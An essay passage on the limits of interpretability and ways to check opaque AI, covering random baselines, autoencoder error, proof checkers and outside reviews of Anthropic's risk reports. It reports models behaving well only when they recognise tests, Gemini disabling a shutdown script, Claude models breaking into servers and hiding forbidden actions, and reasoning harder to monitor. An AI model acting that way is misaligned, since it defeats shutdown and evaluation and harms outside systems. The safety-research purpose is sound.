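Some explanations of a network might predict the same result for every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions. No experiment could distinguish between such explanations, but researchers could use either to predict or control the network. The rival accounts of how language models add, one as a bag of rough rules and the other as angles on a clock, may turn out to be equivalent in this way. Explanations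 are more worrying when they match on everything researchers have tested but predict different results in a situation they haven't.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures thousands of places, so some will match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

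*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Its own experiments show how easily a probe can mislead. The researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can probably learn that the list for "terrible" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has not computed anything about the review's meaning.

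When probed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment probed another model for the latitude and longitude of places. Much of this information was already in the numbers the model looks up for each word, before any layer processed them, though later layers improved on it.

The remedy is fairly cheap. A researcher applies the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and counts the number *k* that score at least as well as the original. The probability of a result this good, if training had made no difference, is then at most about

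$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 copies matches the original, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%. Jenner and colleagues' probe for Leela's follow-up move has passed a comparison with a random network. But such a comparison only rules out explanations that would also fit an untrained network, so several explanations of the trained one may remain.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a set of features, and whatever it fails to rebuild remains unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this remainder was much more important than people outside the field realised. He estimated that if researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers tended to report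 this damage as a small rise in the model's average error, but large models need enormous amounts of computing power for their last small improvements, so a small rise can undo most of the training. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, though he thought it was hard to convert errors into computing power accurately.

Newer autoencoders have not removed the problem. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on them. In December 2025, the company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that the error was still significant and "shows no signs of going away".

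The team also got disappointing results using autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when researchers tried to make models forget particular knowledge. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model recognises the person or thing a question is about. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead of using an autoencoder.

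The remainder may still be explainable. An autoencoder may have too few features, or features may be the wrong kind of part for describing some of what a network does. Researchers can reduce the error by allowing more features to be active at once, but the description of each activation then becomes longer and harder to read. In the extreme case, they could list every number in the activation, which would eliminate the error without explaining what the network is doing.

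### What mathematics rules out

There is a mathematical limit to how far anyone can shorten an explanation without making it wrong. In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), Shrisha Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that stands in for the model. Let *K*(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model *f* on every input. If an explanation *e* also gives the same output on every input, it is one of the programs that *K*(*f*) refers to, so it can't be shorter than the shortest of them:

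$$\text{length}(e)\ge K(f)$$

Any explanation shorter than *K*(*f*) must therefore be wrong about at least one input. This holds for every network, however good the tools become. It is a much better argument than Cheng's appeal to the history of expert systems, though it proves less than it may seem to.

First, *K*(*f*) may be far smaller than the file of weights. The clock-face network has many thousands of weights, but a one-line rule gives its answers: add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is more than 112. No general method can calculate *K*(*f*), so nobody knows how short an exact explanation of a large language model could be.

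The theorem also guarantees only that a short explanation gets at least one input wrong, not how many it gets wrong or whether they matter. A short explanation would satisfy almost everyone if it failed only on random strings of letters, but it would be little use for safety if it failed on the few requests that make a model behave dangerously. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for a limited range of inputs.

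An explanation of a language model might be far too long for one person to read and still let researchers look up how the model reached a particular answer. People use encyclopedias this way, looking up and understanding single articles without reading the whole work.

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it could take too long. A network with 300 components contains about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible circuits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods don't have to check them all, but there are limits to how much time they can save. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of the search are NP-hard. One of these is finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's output on a single input. A method that did this quickly for every network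 would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Some versions stay hard even if the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough.

Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. (The surprisingly fast algorithm for 3-SAT that Claude found in 2026 is not fast enough to settle this.) The results also concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to analyse than the hardest ones anyone could construct.

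Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose a program deletes a network's components one by one until none is left. The network gives the right output at first and fails by the end, so at some point a single deletion breaks it. The circuit just before that deletion works and needs at least one of its components. By repeatedly halving the range it searches, a program can find such a point among a million components in about 20 tests. The circuit may contain many unnecessary components, but researchers can use it as a starting point.

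So mathematically, an exact explanation can't be shorter than a certain length, and there is probably no fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Approximate explanations can still be useful, like the simple formulas that stood in for most of the clock-face network's neurons.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Neither did so because of a theorem.

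Google DeepMind gave up this aim because progress had been disappointing. Its team had run into the autoencoders' errors and into self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers remove, making the results misleading. Models had meanwhile become harder to study, because they now write long chains of thought, use tools and work through many rounds of conversation. The team says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and money, and calls it "one bet among several". Nanda has been blunter in an interview, and according to Robert Wiblin he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

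The team also argues that researchers can do useful work without a complete explanation. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, researchers found a pattern in its activations that went with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Claude, and autoencoders had not provided a better pattern than this simple method.

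The DeepMind team now works on tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority over everything else, and the model always complied.

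Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon stop catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic therefore wants methods that check activations directly. Its models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and its interpretability researchers increasingly investigate why.

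The team used to aim at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. Lindsey presents the change mainly as a response to urgent problems, so it is only weak evidence that the old goal is unattainable. A company that needs to know this month why its model attacked a stranger's server has good reason to postpone a complete explanation, even if it thinks one is possible.

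### Are single neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the pessimists have drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

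In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He attributed most of the confusion to flaws in InceptionV1's design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when he trained a version of the same size on the same data with later design improvements. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

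Cammarata also looked at language models, treating the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation, or poles, separately. From preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some jobs that look unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

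Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically the following month, on a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. They ran three main tests:

- **Sparsity.** For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%.
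- **Number of jobs.** They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had either one job or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Description.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only this, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after the researchers removed the neuron.

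The results make single neurons look much more promising than most researchers had assumed. But some of the tests are easier than they sound. A reader with only a rough idea of what a Colorado neuron does could still tell a passage about Colorado from random text. The simulation is more demanding, but it covers only strong activations and still misses about a quarter of the effect. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in error applies here too, since a rise of 2.9% could hide a larger loss of ability.

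Work by researchers outside Goodfire partly supports the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both, although the topics alone would suggest unrelated functions. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

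A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found with autoencoders.

### From neurons to behaviour

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Goodfire's work during talks about buying or working with the company. The main difficulty in fully explaining a network is that even a perfect list of what each neuron does doesn't explain complex behaviour, just as knowing how each chess piece moves doesn't explain why Anand played a particular move.

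How serious this is depends on how many neurons take part at once, and that number seems to grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) criticizes Goodfire's sparsity figures because they all came from one model. The study tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stop its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so bigger models are sparser in that sense. But the largest model has so many more neurons overall that it needed about twenty times as many to process a token. An explanation of a single token would have to account for all of these neurons and how they affect one another.

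Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but compares it with what researchers first hoped this kind of interpretability would do, which was to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and perhaps predict it. The descriptions predict when a neuron will be active in ordinary text. This falls short of predicting what a model will do in a situation unlike anything in that text, when familiar neurons may be active in unfamiliar combinations.

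Researchers could test whether descriptions of a model's neurons also explain its behaviour. They could give one group of people the descriptions and the connections between neurons, give another group only examples of the model's past behaviour, and ask both to predict what the model will do on unusual prompts. If the first group did clearly better, the descriptions would explain something about the model's behaviour.

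## How can a skill be checked when its workings stay hidden?

Anand did not know the reasons for Wojtaszek's rook move, but he could trust it because someone had analysed it and because Wojtaszek was presumably right about most moves he recommended. The analysis checked that one move, while Wojtaszek's record showed how reliable his recommendations were in general. A program that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong about the case at hand, and one that is wrong half the time may still produce a proof that anyone can check.

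### How much does a clean record show?

A hatchery owner can judge a chick sexer by counting mistakes, and the same method works for a neural network. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

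$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be less than one in 20.

That is good enough for sorting chicks, but not for ruling out rare disasters. A system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses would have a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At a million uses a day, it would fail about ten times daily. To support a failure rate below one in ten million, a tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

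More trials don't help if later cases differ from the tested ones, because the formula assumes that they are similar. The skin cancer detector that made mistakes when a surgeon had marked the skin next to a mole could have had a perfect record on unmarked skin. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition have the same limit, since an expert learns only the regularities of the environment they practised in.

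The problem is worse when a system can recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with recognising them. For a model like this, 3/*n* limits only the failure rate when it treats a situation as a test, and the rate at other times could be anything.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

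The search for these incidents shows another weakness of track records, which is that somebody has to notice the failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, and discovered them only while assembling material for outside reviewers. If a tester notices only a fraction *d* of failures, a record with no noticed failures supports a weaker bound:

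$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{d\,n}$$

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The result is also weaker evidence because the researchers already knew what those four looked like.

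### Checking a proof without trusting its author

People can check some answers, such as the one to Ramanujan's house puzzle, without a record of how they were found. Proof checkers can verify arguments too long for people to follow.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, treats each statement as a description of what would prove it, then checks by fixed rules whether the proof fits the description. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even must give a method for taking any even number *n* = 2*k* and writing its square as twice a whole number. Writing *n*² as 2 × 2*k*² does this. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

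A proof's author therefore doesn't need to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The kernel checks every step, whereas a human judge who sampled a few could easily miss a flaw.

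The proof checker's kernel could contain a mistake, though this seems a small risk next to the possibility that somebody has proved the wrong statement. Kleppmann thinks it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is slightly more cautious and notes that people now ask whether a model might have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs.

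### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied proof checking to software that people already use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which runs them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries, so it can miss a rare failure.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. They show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more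 than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

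This kind of work used to take experts years. The best-known earlier example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. However, its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The proofs for the 123 libraries mostly establish something weaker. A program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would never crash either. (Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. This is closer to showing that the software does its job.)

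### What does a checked proof leave unchecked?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model in the proof matches the real program, or whether the statement being proved means what people intended.

The Theorem project reduced the first problem by working with compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. Keles explains that nobody then has to trust the compiler that produced those instructions. But the proofs still depend on a description of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave, and that description could be wrong.

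Language models often fail at this step when they write the description themselves. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, keeps several computers in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the description in the Raft paper's appendix. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

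Tolmach and Klaus describe an example of the second problem from Cornish and colleagues, who gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45.) The model translated this into Lean but specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

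Somebody therefore has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. This is manageable for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line and uses familiar concepts. Reading the statement for a large program is much harder, and for some skills nobody knows what the statement should be. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify what an engine must do, but no formula captures what makes a seat comfortable. Similarly, Spangher and colleagues found that programs that check answers could barely predict which answers people would accept.

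Proof checking works without anyone explaining how they reached an answer, as long as people can state what makes an answer right, which they can do for checkmate but not for a gripping story.

### Models that prove their own answers

A proof checker can also be part of a model's training. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed program, the verifier. The verifier must be sound, meaning that on every question it has only a tiny probability of accepting a wrong answer, whatever model produced it. The model's success rate at producing acceptable proofs, however, is an average over many questions.

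They tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof consists of two more numbers, 4 and −5:

$$4\times 252-5\times 198=18$$

The verifier first confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 18 and can't be larger than 18. The verifier doesn't need to know how the model found 18, 4 or −5.

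An ordinary small transformer gave the right answer almost every time but could not prove it. One trained on examples of successful proofs convinced the verifier 60% of the time, and rewarding it for convincing the verifier raised this to 78%. A model that also learned from the intermediate steps of the calculation reached 96%. When such a model fails, the verifier rejects the answer, so the user at least finds out.

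Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far combining a model with a checker has come since then. But the checker must already exist, and someone must have written down the standard it applies.

### Proving things about the network itself

Instead of checking answers one by one, researchers can try to prove from a network's weights how often it will be right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 one-layer transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The aim was to prove the highest possible value of *b* in this statement, where *M*(*t*) is the network's answer to a randomly chosen list *t*:

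$$\Pr\big[M(t)=\max(t)\big]\ge b$$

The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

The researchers then found that a network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, whatever the order of the list, and then copies what it attends to. The proof can therefore use simplified lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one and one other. If the network is right on all the simplified lists that can be made from a given list, even when their order is unfavorable, it is right on that list too. The proof has to consider at most about 262,000 combinations of three numbers. Other proofs use more of the mechanism and are shorter still.

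| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network makes the proof far shorter, but the guarantee is weaker because the explanation is incomplete. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. For instance, deleting the part of the attention that depends on a number's position barely changed the networks' average accuracy, but a short proof still has to allow for that part always pushing towards the wrong answer.

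These allowances add up quickly. Suppose 100 parts of a network can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they will mostly cancel and typically total about 1. Without information about how the shifts combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, which may make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key challenge for the method.

Compact proofs are also a good test of explanations. The small XOR network from the previous section had thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests. A proof is stricter because it penalises an explanation for everything it leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

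The method has not scaled nearly as well as proofs about software. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended it to small networks that had learned group operations, such as addition on a clock face. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries.

AI can now write very long proofs, so the labour involved is no longer the main obstacle. But parts of a network remain unexplained, and a proof still needs a formal definition of a good answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "sound medical advice".

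### Can people be justified in trusting a process they don't understand?

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a definition that much of this debate uses. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its elements that are relevant to whether its results are justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, such as a climate model that performs far more calculations than anyone could follow.

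By Humphreys's definition, a proof with 13 million lines is opaque to any human reader, yet people have excellent grounds for accepting it. So opacity alone can't make a belief unjustified.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives true results most of the time. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against its design and the world, checks that the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgment.

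Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to the older theory. He imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but he seems irrational to hold it. Durán and Formanek can answer this objection fairly well, because they require evidence of reliability. If Norman had kept a record of his visions and found that they were nearly always correct, he could reasonably trust the next one.

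The generality problem is harder to answer. Any judgment belongs to many types of process at once, and these can have different success rates. A diagnosis might come from a model that is right 98% of the time overall, 90% of the time on children and 60% of the time on children with a rare disease. To say how reliable the process was, someone has to decide which group's success rate to use. Knowing how the model works would help, since it might show which differences between patients affect its output. An excellent average doesn't remove this problem, which is the philosophical form of the worry about changed conditions.

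Expert judgment also becomes less useful as systems overtake the experts. Grandmasters can tell whether a weak program plays sensibly, but AlphaZero's best moves looked unnatural to them. Game results can show whether such moves work, but in fields without comparable results, perhaps nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar judgment is brilliant or wrong.

Durán and Formanek seem right that trust doesn't require understanding every step. But how much trust is justified depends on the evidence of reliability, which is weakest for rare failures and new situations.

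### Outside reviews of Anthropic's models

Anthropic has to make this kind of judgment about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment, or unintended aims, that nobody has noticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

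METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

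The margin had narrowed by November, when METR assessed newer models with much more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concludes that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Whether a model has hidden aims is harder to settle, and METR reviewed that part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that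 its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning doesn't require anyone to understand a model's aims, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. Testers still have to make sure the model isn't hiding what it can do. Limited capabilities are a temporary reason for confidence, so reviewers have to repeat the assessment for each stronger model.
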